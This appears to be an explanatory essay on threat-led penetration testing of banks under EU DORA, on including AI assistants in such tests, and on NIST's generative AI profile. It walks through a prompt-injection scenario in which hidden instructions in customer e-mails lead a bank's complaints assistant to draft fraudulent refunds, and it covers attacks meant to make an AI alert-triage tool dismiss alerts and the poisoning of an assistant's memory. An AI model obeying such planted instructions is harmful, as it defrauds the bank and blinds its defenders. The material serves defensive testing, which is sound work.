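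The delegated regulation adds minimum levels of experience. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Together, the team members must have taken part in at least five previous assignments, and the company needs five references. A threat intelligence provider needs three references and a team of at least two.

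One company may supply both the intelligence and the testers if it uses separate staff for each. At the end of the test, the testers must remove any backdoors and malware they installed, securely delete the passwords they obtained and tell the bank which accounts they compromised.

Some firms may use their own employees as testers. These firms need the authority's approval, enough dedicated staff and safeguards against conflicts of interest. The team must have a lead and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's ICT company for at least a year. The threat intelligence provider must still be external, and so must the testers in every third test. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal.

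Banks that the ECB classifies as significant, including the imaginary bank, must use only external testers. This avoids the awkwardness of employees attacking systems that they or their colleagues helped build. But external testers need time to learn how the bank works, which a real attacker with an accomplice inside would already know.

### Bringing in suppliers

A firm can't leave a system out of the test just because a supplier runs it. Under Article 26, the firm has to identify the outsourced services that support its critical or important functions, and it must take steps to ensure that any supplier in scope participates.

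The supplier's role depends on the service. One of its managers may join the control team, while its security staff defend their systems without knowing about the test. Take a vendor that hosts the bank's payment software. If nobody at the vendor knew about the test, its staff might block the bank's access or alert other customers. But the number who know has to stay small for the test to show how staff respond to an attack.

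A test attack on a shared supplier could also harm customers outside finance, such as a hospital that uses the same servers. It could affect the quality or security of the services those customers receive, or the confidentiality of their data. If a financial firm reasonably expects such harm, it can agree in writing with the supplier to hold a pooled test. The supplier then hires an external tester directly, and several financial firms take part under the direction of one of them. At least one scenario must include the supplier's own systems. The pooled test counts as a threat-led test for every participating firm.

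Pooled testing appeals to a supplier that would otherwise face separate tests for 20 banks. But it also lets the supplier hire its own testers, so the lead firm needs to make sure they have enough freedom to find embarrassing weaknesses. Each participating firm still has to assess its own risks.

Pooled tests may be rare among the largest banks, because the ECB plans to use them only in exceptional cases, if a bank proposes one and the supplier is willing. A bank therefore shouldn't assume it can put off its own test until a large cloud company agrees to a pooled one.

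A joint test covers firms in the same group that share systems or use the same ICT company within the group. Authorities should prefer a joint test if it saves money without weakening the testing. PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* notes that the ESAs count groups' internal providers among the third parties behind major ICT incidents, so a bank has good reason to test its sister company's systems too.

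### What the tests have found

The most useful public evidence comes from Britain. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), published with the other UK financial regulators and last updated in January 2026, summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure. Testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. The regulators don't give the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. One test can also include many small successes that never threaten an important service.

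Testers found mostly familiar weaknesses, including unpatched computers, weak passwords, accounts with too much access, and security alerts that missed the early stages of an attack. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. In some firms, an intruder could move from the software development network to the one that runs live services.

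The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or a malicious insider. The simulated attackers included state groups with advanced tools, but many of the weaknesses they exploited would also have helped much less capable criminals.

Firms also rated their own ability to gather and use threat intelligence, and the scores exceeded their targets in every area. These scores are consistent with the test results, because a firm can know a lot about its attackers and still fail to notice them, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about self-assessments.

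Carl Hunt of the consultancy Beyond Blue points out in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* that many of these problems have persisted for years. Firms may not be acting on their results, but outsiders can't tell whether the same firms keep making the same mistakes, because the regulators test different firms in different years and don't publish results for each one. The Bank of England advises firms to check that their fixes reduce the risk, which suggests that installing a fix is not always enough.

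The tests still reveal things that lighter reviews could miss. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts them with US bank assessments, which don't involve the same kind of attack on live systems.

No comparable summary of DORA tests seems to be available yet. This isn't surprising, because a bank notified when the delegated regulation took effect in July 2025 would have finished around September 2026 if it used all the time allowed. Authorities may also want to wait until they have enough results to keep individual firms anonymous.

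Ordinary supervision suggests that the tests will find many weaknesses. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest yearly review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. However, a deficiency can be a missing policy or an old server, which doesn't necessarily give an attacker a way in.

### Cost, danger and a shortage of testers

The tests are expensive. The Austrian FMA calls them very resource-intensive, but published cost figures are scarce. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a compliance guide from a company that doesn't have to run these tests, gives a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 without naming a source. At the upper figure, a test every three years would cost about €170,000 a year, which a systemically important bank can afford. Staff time may be a bigger burden, particularly for the security experts who have to write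 reports and fix problems alongside their usual work.

The EU's main reply is that only a small percentage of financial firms have to pay for the tests. There is also an economic argument for making them compulsory. A bank's failure can hurt other banks and their customers, so a bank that considers only its own losses will probably spend too little on security.

Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) reports that the number of critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by 41.2% in connection with the ECB's cyber stress test. This suggests that banks improve their defences when a supervisor examines them. However, the stress test was a different exercise from a threat-led test, so the figure can't show that threat-led tests are worth their cost.

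The danger to live services is a more serious concern. The European Commission acknowledges that testers could crash systems, interrupt services, or damage or disclose data. The firm remains responsible for any harm, even if it followed the rules and received an attestation. Insurance may cover some of the cost, but it doesn't prevent disruption to customers, such as late wage payments.

Careful planning can reduce the danger. Testers are not allowed to deliberately interrupt critical functions or make uncontrolled changes, and the control team can pause the attack. The bank could also choose flags that show what an attacker could do without causing harm. For example, the testers could release a one-euro payment between two accounts set up for the test, which would show that they could have released a larger one. To show that they could shut down a server, they could demonstrate administrator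 access without shutting it down.

Some risk remains because a tester can trigger an unknown fault in an old system just by scanning it. The Bank of England's summary doesn't report how often tests cause outages, so this risk is hard to weigh against the benefits. A firm with fragile systems should probably fix known problems before the attack begins, although it can't postpone a compulsory test indefinitely.

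The supply of qualified testers may be the most serious practical problem. According to an ECB paper from September 2024, the tests require specific skills and can be challenging for firms and authorities that are new to them. If 90 of the 110 banks under the ECB's direct supervision had to test every three years, they would need about 30 tests a year. Insurers, trading venues and payment companies would compete for the same testers.

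Demand for testers may also peak towards the end of the first window. A bank notified in December 2026 that used all the time allowed would finish in early 2028, around or just after the January deadline. The best testing companies may have no free teams by then.

Joint tests can save work. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can also hire testers who don't meet all the experience requirements, if the firm reduces the added risk and the authority accepts its choice. The regulators could relax these requirements further, but an inexperienced team is more likely to damage a live system and less likely to find a subtle weakness.

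The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change providers between tests, because a new team brings different methods. Reusing a provider would be convenient, since its testers already know the firm, but regulators will question firms that do so. The imaginary bank would benefit from starting its search for testers as soon as the notification arrives, and from asking for the names of the individual testers as well as the company's references.

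## How can an AI system be included in a threat-led test?

The rules for threat-led tests contain almost nothing about AI. The term doesn't appear in Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, where the closest match is a requirement for the threat intelligence report to cover "technological trends". The ECB's guide for the banks it supervises directly has no separate instructions for AI either.

Supervisors have written much more about attackers who use AI than about attacks on a bank's own AI. The ESAs' 31 July statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), suggests that firms list AI components in their inventories and simulate AI-enhanced attacks in their resilience tests. These suggestions are only examples and create no new requirements. In the ECB's July letter to banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) suggests exercises for very fast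 attacks and for disruption at a supplier, but doesn't ask banks to put their own AI systems into a threat-led test.

The ESAs describe the EU's rules as technology-neutral. A bank therefore doesn't have to test a system just because it uses AI, but it can't leave one out for that reason either. An AI assistant qualifies for a test on the same grounds as a payment server.

### When an AI system is in scope

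An AI system belongs in the test if it supports one of the critical or important functions the bank has put in scope. A model that screens payments for fraud is a clear case, because without it payments would stop or go out unchecked.

An AI system can also matter because it offers a way into such a function. The imaginary bank's complaints assistant enters draft refunds in the payment system, and payments are in scope, even though the bank had a reasonable case for leaving complaint handling out of its test. The delegated regulation's scoping criteria include a function's interconnectedness with other functions. For suppliers' systems, one factor in the ECB's guide is how far they can adversely affect the systems in scope. The bank could sensibly consider the same factor for its own AI.

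| AI system at the bank | Connection to payments | Include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service assistant | Enters draft refunds in the payment system | Yes |
| Summaries in the payment software | Influence what the clerk approves | Yes |
| Programming assistant for the payments team | Writes code that will later handle payments | Yes |
| Tool that sorts security alerts | Could hide an attack on payments from the defenders | Yes |
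| Chatbot for the staff handbook | None, though it may describe helpdesk procedures | Probably not |

The alert-sorting tool is easy to overlook because it belongs to the defenders. It reads log entries, some of which contain text that an attacker chose. Testers could try to make the tool dismiss the alerts about their own attack. Buch wants banks to improve their AI-enabled defences, so more banks will probably have such a tool by their next test.

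The bank should name each AI system in the scope document, because the delegated regulation forbids testers from including out-of-scope systems without authorisation. If the bank forgets one, the control team lead and the test managers can approve a change of scope later.

The test also needs suitable testers. The regulation requires a red team to have skills such as reconnaissance, social engineering and physical break-ins, but it does not require experience with language models. The bank should ask for at least one tester who has attacked AI agents before.

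### The refund fraud as a test scenario

Suppose the bank lists the assistant among the systems that support payments. The ledger check now stops false claims of a double charge, so the scenario uses goodwill payments, which depend on the clerk.

**Threat intelligence.** The threat intelligence provider reports on a fraud group that makes false refund claims to online shops. The group uses accounts in other people's names, asks for small sums and moves the money on within hours. It has recently begun hiding instructions for AI assistants in its messages. If the provider had found no such group, the bank could have used the one forward-looking scenario that the regulation allows.

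**Aim.** The group wants money, so the flag is an approved goodwill payment to an account that the testers control. The scope document must include the security property that each flag concerns. This flag concerns integrity, because the bank's records would show a payment that nobody had a good reason to make.

**Safeguard.** The testers capture the flag when a clerk approves the payment, so no money needs to leave the bank. A member of the control team who works in payment operations places a hold on five test accounts. Any approved payment to these accounts waits in a queue that the clerks can't see, and the control team cancels it. The team tests the hold with a one-euro payment before the attack begins.

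The testers pose as customers and e-mail the assistant, trying to make it draft a goodwill payment through the refund tool. The test plan limits them to ten e-mails a week and forbids any attempt to obtain real customers' data.

**Leg-ups.** The control team provides the test accounts at the start, because the testers can't legally open accounts with false papers. If no e-mail has produced a draft after three weeks, the testers receive the assistant's system prompt. If no clerk has approved a draft after six weeks, the testers may enter drafts directly through the refund tool's account.

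The testers practise on a copy of the assistant until about one e-mail in 20 produces a draft. They then send 60 e-mails to the live mailbox over six weeks and get three drafts, all of which the clerks decline. The control team therefore provides the last leg-up by letting the testers enter 20 drafts of their own. The clerks approve one, and the hold stops the payment.

The testers showed that each step can work, but they never completed the whole path without help. If one e-mail in 20 succeeds against the assistant and the clerks approve one in 20 of the resulting drafts, about one e-mail in 400 would lead to a payment, and a fraud group could send 400 e-mails in an afternoon. These are rough figures from small samples.

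**Detection.** The blue team's report covers five attack steps.

| Attack step | What the defenders' records show | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hostile e-mails | The mail filter flagged nine | Nobody read the warnings |
| Three drafts from the assistant | The log recorded each tool call | No alert was set up for unusual goodwill drafts |
| Clerks' refusals | Two clerks noted an odd request | Nobody told the security team |
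| 20 drafts entered directly | An alert showed drafts without a matching e-mail | An analyst closed it as a software fault |
| One approved payment | Fraud monitoring flagged it the next morning | The fraud team opened a case |

The defenders had evidence of every step, but their only useful response came the next morning. Without the hold, the money would have left the bank within an hour. I would judge the logging as good and the detection as poor. The clerks did fairly well, declining 22 of the 23 drafts. The easiest improvement is probably to send their notes about odd requests to the security team.

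### Difficulties particular to AI

#### An attack may work only once in many tries

With sixty live e-mails, the testers will probably find an attack that works once in 20 tries, but will almost certainly miss one that works once in 2,000. They should therefore do most of their work on a copy of the assistant, where they can send thousands of e-mails without affecting a customer's case. The copy needs the same model version, system prompt and tools, with the refund tool connected to a dummy payment system. If the bank helps to build it, the testers should record that help as a leg-up in their report. The testers can then use the live e-mails to check whether the real assistant behaves like the copy.

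A leg-up at each step also keeps one unlucky result from ending the scenario. In the refund example, the e-mails alone never produced a payment, but the bank still learned how its clerks and analysts responded.

#### The test can leave traces

The software around a rented model may store what the model reads in an e-mail, even though the model's weights don't change. Each of the testers' e-mails could therefore leave a false note in the assistant's memory. If the testers write only as test customers, and the software keeps customers' notes separate, the false notes can't affect anyone else. The control team should keep a list of these notes and delete them after the test.

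Reference data is more dangerous to alter because every customer's case may draw on it. If a scenario involves a false page in the policy library, the testers should plant it in the copy of the system. On the live system, they could show that they have permission to edit the page and then add a harmless marker, such as an extra space.

The regulation requires testers to plan for the case where a firm later restores a backup that may contain their malware or tools. The plan also needs to cover the assistant's memory notes, because a backup made during the week of the test will bring back the false notes if the bank restores it a year later. Under the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, firms should also check before the test that they can back up and restore the systems in scope. For the assistant, these should include the memory and the policy library as well as the servers. The bank also needs to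 keep the test e-mails out of any data it uses for fine-tuning.

#### The supplier may forbid the attack

The hostile e-mails pass through the bank's mailbox to the model supplier, whose terms may prohibit attempts to defeat its safeguards. The TIBER-EU framework calls for a thorough legal analysis and relies on the tested firm's consent to settle many of the legal concerns, but the bank can't consent on the supplier's behalf.

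A test that breaches the supplier's terms could also stop the assistant from answering real customers, if the supplier's automatic systems detected the attack and suspended the bank's account. During the preparation phase, the bank should get written permission that covers the dates, the accounts, the kinds of attack and the maximum number of messages. One person at the supplier, preferably a member of the control team, should be able to reverse a suspension.

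Some suppliers will refuse, in which case the bank can assume that the model has failed and test everything after it. The control team gives the testers the refund tool's account at the start, and the testers enter the drafts that a hijacked assistant would have produced, so no hostile text reaches the supplier. This tests the ledger check, the clerks and the alerts, which are the parts the bank can improve, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could hijack the model. The bank should record the refusal in the scope document and raise it when the contract comes up for renewal.

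#### Other customers share the model

Sixty e-mails are too few to slow the service for the supplier's other customers, but flooding the model with long messages or attacking the software that serves it could. The test plan should therefore limit the testers to the bank's own account, cap their traffic and forbid any attempt to reach other customers' data.

A bank needs the supplier's cooperation to find out whether the supplier isolates its customers from one another. A pooled test would be the best method, but such tests will probably be rare, so most banks will have to rely on the results of the supplier's own tests.

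An e-mail that hijacks one bank's assistant may work on every other assistant that uses the same model. The control team should therefore report a serious weakness to the supplier straight away and protect the collection of successful e-mails as carefully as it would stolen passwords.

#### Logs may not show why the model acted

The blue team has to analyse the root cause of each successful attack. A complete log shows the e-mail, the policy passages that the search returned and the call to the refund tool, but not what made the model call it. The model's own explanation is not reliable evidence, because it is just more text from the same model.

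The bank can get a better answer by running the case that succeeded 200 times on the copy, then another 200 times without the suspicious sentence. If the first set produces ten bad drafts and the second produces none, the sentence was very probably the cause. This works only if the bank has saved the full input and can still use the same model version, so the control team should check before the attack starts that both will be available. The replay after the test is a good time to run the experiment, because the testers can explain what they intended each e-mail to do.

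Even then, the bank may never learn why that sentence worked on the model. Knowing which control should have stopped the draft is usually enough for the remediation plan.

### How AI changes the assumed attacker

The adversaries that a threat-led test imitates now also have AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the European Systemic Risk Board warned in summer 2026 that frontier models can carry out full-scale cyberattacks on their own.

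The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provides strong evidence for this. It reports on a test in AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for measuring how well models attack. The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

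The attacks were cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, an attacker who expected to fail nine times in ten could make ten attempts for less than $1,700.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public versions may refuse the same work. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security team was watching the network. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended bank unnoticed. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now.

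Suppliers' safeguards may not hold attackers back for long. An attacker can run an open-weight model without any supplier's filters, and AISI found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match closed models' most recent jumps in capability.

The assumed attacker's abilities still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A scenario in which a small fraud group can break through any defence would therefore be unrealistic.

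*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two real cases. In one, from June 2026, an attacker built a laboratory in which several AI agents tried out malware on different security products. The agents searched published research for new techniques, tested them and reported the results. In the other, from February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services for a widespread attack. The attacker got into several devices with stolen credentials, helped by weak passwords and the lack of a second login step.

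These cases suggest different changes to a test. An attacker with a laboratory may already know how to avoid the bank's security software, so the testers should have a copy of that software to practise on. In the February attack, AI let an unskilled person try old methods on many targets. A bank that requires a second login step would have been much harder to attack this way.

The bank should also test its response to a fast attack. Twelve weeks of careful work is suitable for imitating a patient intelligence service, but an AI agent might try to cross the network in one night. At least one scenario could include a fast phase, in which the testers prepare their tools in advance and then move as quickly as they safely can. This would show whether the bank's night staff can isolate a computer within minutes or must reach a manager first. AISI's ranges can't be used to test this because they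 have no active defenders.

The ESAs suggest that red teams could use AI themselves. This would let them imitate real attackers more accurately, but an autonomous agent on a live payment network could stray outside the agreed scope or do a lot of damage before anyone stopped it. A cautious bank would let the agent search for weaknesses and propose each step, and have a human tester carry out any step that changes a live system. The contract should cover where the agent's data goes, because the testers' AI supplier might otherwise receive a detailed description of the bank's weaknesses.

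### Is a test every three years enough?

In the three years between tests, the bank's developers may edit the system prompt every month, and the supplier may retire a model version within a year. By the next test, the assistant may have little in common with the one the testers attacked.

Attackers' capabilities also change quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. Less than eight months later, two models beat a much harder network in every attempt.

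AISI also estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow about eightfold during the 14 months that one threat-led test can take, and about 200-fold in three years. With the eight-month doubling time that AISI had estimated a few months earlier, it would grow about 23-fold in three years. This gap is a good reason not to rely on either forecast, but both imply a much stronger attacker by the next test.

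Running full tests more often is impractical because they are expensive and there are too few testers. A bank could not keep up if it ran one for every new model version.

A better approach is to keep testing the whole bank every three years and repeat parts of the test's scenarios when something relevant changes. The bank already has the test accounts, the hold, the copy of the assistant and e-mails that once worked, so a small team could probably repeat one step within a week or two.

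| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or supplier | E-mails to the copy, with new attacks as well as old ones, then a few to the live mailbox |
| New tool or higher payment limit | The path from the assistant to that tool, including the alerts |
| New source of text, such as attachments | The entry step, through that source |
| New approval screen or fewer clerks | The clerks' review of prepared drafts |
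| New kind of attack in use elsewhere | The entry step, with that attack |

Tests of this kind need no new law, because DORA's ordinary testing programme already covers larger changes. The ESAs warn that periodic checks such as annual penetration tests may not be enough against attackers who work continuously. Clancy's December article mentions calls for "quick and dirty" answers from the authorities, and encouraging these tests would be one of the easier answers.

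One reasonable objection is that the present system may be working fairly well, since cyberattacks account for relatively few of the major incidents that firms report under DORA, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. Another is that many of the weaknesses in the British tests, such as passwords in shared folders, have nothing to do with the latest model. Both are good arguments for keeping the full test as it is, but weaker arguments against spending a week testing an assistant that has just gained access to a new payment tool.

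Secrecy is a more awkward problem, because the defenders will soon learn to expect a test if one follows every release. The control team could wait a random number of weeks after each change, but the new version would be in use without a live test during that time. For most changes, the bank could test the copy before release and keep secrecy for the live part of the test.

The bank also has to decide how much testing each change needs. A new greeting in the system prompt could in principle affect how the model responds to an attack, but the weekly test e-mails should be enough to check that. A change in what the assistant can do with money needs more testing. If the bank let it release payments without a clerk, the refund scenario would lose its main safeguard, and the bank could learn very little about the new risk from the old result. The ECB can change how often tests take place, and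 it would have a good reason to ask that bank for a full one early.

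## What does NIST's generative AI profile say about information security?

DORA requires the bank to test its assistant, but the bank has to decide for itself what to ask about a language model. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), published in July 2024, describes twelve risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) and suggests a long list of actions for managing them.

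The broader framework dates from January 2023 and is voluntary for organisations in any industry. It divides their work into four functions. Govern (GV) covers policies and responsibilities, Map (MP) covers the system's purpose and risks, Measure (MS) covers tests and metrics, and Manage (MG) covers the response to the risks found. A profile applies these functions to a particular setting or technology. Each action's code shows where it belongs, so GV-1.6-001 is the first action under Govern 1.6.

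### Two security risks and a supply-chain risk

Information security is one of the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile. The other eleven are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confident false statements; dangerous, violent or hateful content; loss of privacy; environmental damage; harmful bias; poor interaction between people and AI; misinformation; breaches of intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and weaknesses in third-party components.

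Several of these risks affect the bank's assistant. The risk of poor interaction includes automation bias, people's tendency to defer too much to automated systems. For example, a clerk might approve whatever the assistant drafts. But most of the material for a security assessment is in section 2.9, on information security, and section 2.12, on third-party components.

Section 2.9 names two security risks. The first is that generative AI helps attackers by making hacking, malware and phishing easier or more automatic. NIST cited reports that language models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. That was a fair description in 2024, but the UK AI Security Institute's December results show that it now understates the risk. The bank would face this risk even if it used no AI.

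The second risk is that generative AI can itself be attacked. NIST describes direct and indirect prompt injection, data poisoning, and the theft of training data, code or model weights. It also warns that attackers can learn undisclosed facts about a closed model by sending it queries. It concludes that conventional security practices "may need to adapt or evolve", which is rather mild. The bank's most effective protections, such as the ledger check, are conventional, but the bank had to understand prompt injection to know where to put them.

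Section 2.12 covers datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries from outside suppliers. Relying on such suppliers is an old problem, and NIST gives three reasons why generative AI makes it worse. The training data may be too large for people to vet, the difficulty of training large models leads many organisations to reuse the same few, and companies build these models into many other products and services. With so many components, it can also be hard to trace a fault to any one of them. If the bank's assistant drafts a bad refund, the cause could be the model, the gateway library, a policy page or the customer's e-mail.

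The section adds that the datasets people use to compare models can contain wrong labels. A buyer who chooses the model with the best benchmark score may therefore be relying on labeling errors.

### The actions an assessor can use

The suggested actions fill more than thirty pages. NIST notes that some apply to developers, not to organisations that deploy a finished system, so an assessor can skip many of them. The actions most useful to the bank fall into five groups.

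**Inventory.** NIST suggests that organisations list their generative AI systems in their AI inventory (GV-1.6-001). Each entry can include the underlying model and its version, how the organisation accesses it, where its data came from, known problems and who oversees it (GV-1.6-003). NIST also suggests defining any exemptions for AI embedded in other software (GV-1.6-002). An exemption is reasonable for a spelling checker, but the bank shouldn't exempt the summaries in its payment software, because they can influence a clerk's decision.

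**Supplier checks and contracts.** GV-6.1-004 calls for contracts that specify security requirements, quality standards, and who owns and may use the content. GV-6.1-007 calls for a list of every outside party with access to the organisation's content, and lists of approved technologies and suppliers. GV-6.1-009 extends due diligence to open-source tools and AI embedded in other products. It also suggests looking up suppliers in incident and vulnerability databases. This takes an hour or two and may reveal problems the supplier didn't mention.

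**Supplier incidents and fallbacks.** In GV-6.2-003, NIST suggests that organizations write response plans for incidents at suppliers, decide who is responsible for each part, and rehearse the plans regularly. GV-6.2-006 covers testing fallbacks. NIST says a fallback may include manual work, so having clerks answer e-mails themselves would count.

GV-6.2-007 is less clear. Under it, organisations should review contracts and "avoid arbitrary or capricious termination" of critical services, which probably means that a supplier shouldn't be able to end one without good reason. Contracts should also assign liability, cover changes to the system over time, require notice of serious incidents and set response times. These terms can't guarantee continuous service, so GV-6.2-006 matters more.

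**Adversarial testing.** The profile suggests planning regular adversarial tests for vulnerabilities, manipulation and misuse (MP-2.3-005). It also suggests role-playing exercises, red-teaming or chaos testing (MP-5.1-005). In chaos testing, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. At the bank, they could make the policy library return an empty page and check whether the assistant reports that it found nothing or invents a policy.

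**Security measurement.** The relevant actions are all under Measure 2.7.

| Action | What it suggests | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-001 | Assess threats such as backdoors, compromised dependencies and data breaches | Score the attack paths on the bank's map |
| MS-2.7-004 | Choose metrics for how well security measures work | Count hostile e-mails that the mail filter misses |
| MS-2.7-006 | Measure how many security recommendations the organisation carries out | Track repairs after the threat-led test |
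| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system against several kinds of attack | Send hostile e-mails to a copy of the assistant |
| MS-2.7-008 | Verify that fine-tuning hasn't weakened safety and security | Repeat the tests after training the form-filling model |
| MS-2.7-009 | Regularly check that security measures still work | Try to open another customer's notes from a test account |

Some of these metrics can mislead. NIST gives the number of unauthorised access attempts as an example for MS-2.7-004, but a rise could mean that attackers are more active or that the bank has become better at noticing them. Under MS-2.7-006, if the bank has carried out 18 of 20 recommendations, its rate is 90% even if the other two concern the refund tool. The assessor should therefore ask for the list of outstanding recommendations as well as the percentage.

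### Four checks on the bank's assistant

The profile's actions, such as "inventory all third-party entities", describe tasks. An assessor needs to turn each one into a check that the bank could fail, and should decide in advance what evidence would be enough. The profile contains no checks or evidence, so the ones below are examples for the imaginary bank.

| Action | Check | Evidence that would satisfy the assessor |
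|---|---|---|
| GV-1.6-003 | Pick ten of last week's cases and compare the logged model version with the inventory | All ten match, and the entry lists known problems and the clerk's role |
| GV-6.1-007 | Export every outside token and account that can read e-mails, case notes or policy pages | Each belongs to an approved company and has an owner at the bank and an expiry date |
| GV-6.2-006 | Block the key to the supplier's account for one working day | Records of the switching time and the backlog, with a reviewed sample of answers |
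| MS-2.7-007 | Attack a copy of the assistant in every way the action names that is relevant to the bank | A dated report with the model version, saved inputs, and attempts and successes for each attack |

#### The inventory entry

The assessor compares the inventory with the logs because an entry can be out of date. If the log shows a newer model version, the bank's test results may apply to a model it no longer uses. The assessor should repeat the check for the summaries in the payment software. If the vendor refuses to name the model, the entry should record the refusal so nobody mistakes a blank field for an oversight.

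#### The list of outsiders with access

The assessor has to start from an export of the tokens that the bank's systems currently accept, because the purchasing department's list of companies it pays would miss a free plug-in that an employee connected to the mailbox last spring. One live token for a company that stopped working for the bank a year ago would fail this check. Drift's customers could have used the same kind of export to see what Drift's tokens could reach.

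#### The fallback

The bank has already run its fallback model for a day, but it knew when the test was coming. This time the assessor warns only the managers and the control room. The fallback model stays off for the second half of the day so that the test also covers manual work.

Suppose the bank receives 600 e-mails a day and a clerk can answer 60. Ten clerks could keep up without AI. With six clerks, the backlog would grow by 240 e-mails a day and reach 2,880 after 12 business days, about as long as Anthropic's two models were unavailable in June 2026. The afternoon's results would show whether clerks who are used to correcting drafts can still answer 60 e-mails a day when they have to write the replies themselves.

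#### The red-team exercise

MS-2.7-007 names several attacks on AI systems. Prompt injection is relevant to any assistant that reads strangers' e-mails. Data poisoning, in the wider sense, would mean planting a false page in the copy's policy library. Sponge examples are inputs designed to use as much computing power as possible, so the testers should send very long messages and check whether a spending limit stops them.

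The action also lists model extraction (copying a model by using its answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). These are mostly the supplier's problem while the bank rents the model. If the bank fine-tuned its own form-filling model on customers' e-mails, membership inference could reveal that a particular person had complained, and the bank would have to test for it.

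The bank should set its pass mark before it sees the results. For example, it could require no more than two bad drafts in 200 attempts and no draft for more than €100. If it waits, the people who want to launch the assistant will be tempted to accept whatever result they got.

Action MS-1.3-003 is to verify that the people running such exercises don't also develop the model being tested. According to NIST's appendix on testing, red teams should also know the field in which the organisation will use the system. At the bank, an experienced refund clerk could therefore be as valuable to the team as a second language-model specialist.

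### Missing thresholds, too much provenance and too little on agents

The profile sets no pass marks and has no test procedures. GV-1.3-002 tells organisations to set their own minimum thresholds for approving a system. MS-2.7-007 doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how skilled the testers should be or what success rate is acceptable. One bank could send ten hostile e-mails copied from a website, another could spend a month writing thousands, and both could truthfully report that they had followed the action. A customer or supervisor can therefore learn very little from a claim to have "implemented NIST AI 600-1" without the test reports.

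NIST warns in an appendix that current methods of testing before deployment may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real use. It also notes that small changes in a prompt can widen the gap between benchmark results and real-world behaviour. Given the state of the science in 2024, any official pass mark would have been partly a guess.

A second weakness is how much attention the profile gives to content provenance, which means records of where content came from and how it has changed, including watermarks. Of the nine actions under Measure 2.7, which is meant to cover security and resilience, three are mainly about provenance or authenticity. MS-2.7-002 compares provenance methods with industry standards, MS-2.7-003 suggests surveying users on their satisfaction with AI-generated content and how authentic they find it, and MS-2.7-005 measures the reliability of watermarks and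 similar methods. These actions could help a news organisation worried about fake videos, but they would not stop anyone from stealing money through the bank's refund tool.

The profile has this emphasis because, according to its introduction, the public working group that helped NIST covered only governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and the suggested actions mainly address those four subjects. This also explains why the actions on supplier incidents are fairly thorough, while there is no action for limiting which tools a model may call or which records its account may open, even though those limits do more for the bank's security than anything under Measure 2.7.

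The profile dates from 2024, when most organisations were worried about what a chatbot might write, and its age is most obvious in its treatment of AI agents. The actions mention them only once, in MS-2.7-001, which includes "autonomous agents" in a list of threats. Prompt injection also appears only once in the actions, as an example in brackets, although section 2.9 explains it well. An assessor who worked through the profile line by line could still approve an assistant whose refund tool accepted any amount and any account number.

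### Is it fair to expect more from a voluntary profile?

The best reply to these criticisms is that NIST wrote the profile for organisations to adapt. No single threshold would suit all the hospitals, game studios and banks that can use it. A game character that follows a player's hidden instruction once in 200 attempts does little harm, but the same failure rate in a bank's assistant may cost the bank money. NIST says that implementation will vary with the risk, the system and the people involved, and it leaves each organisation to choose the relevant actions.

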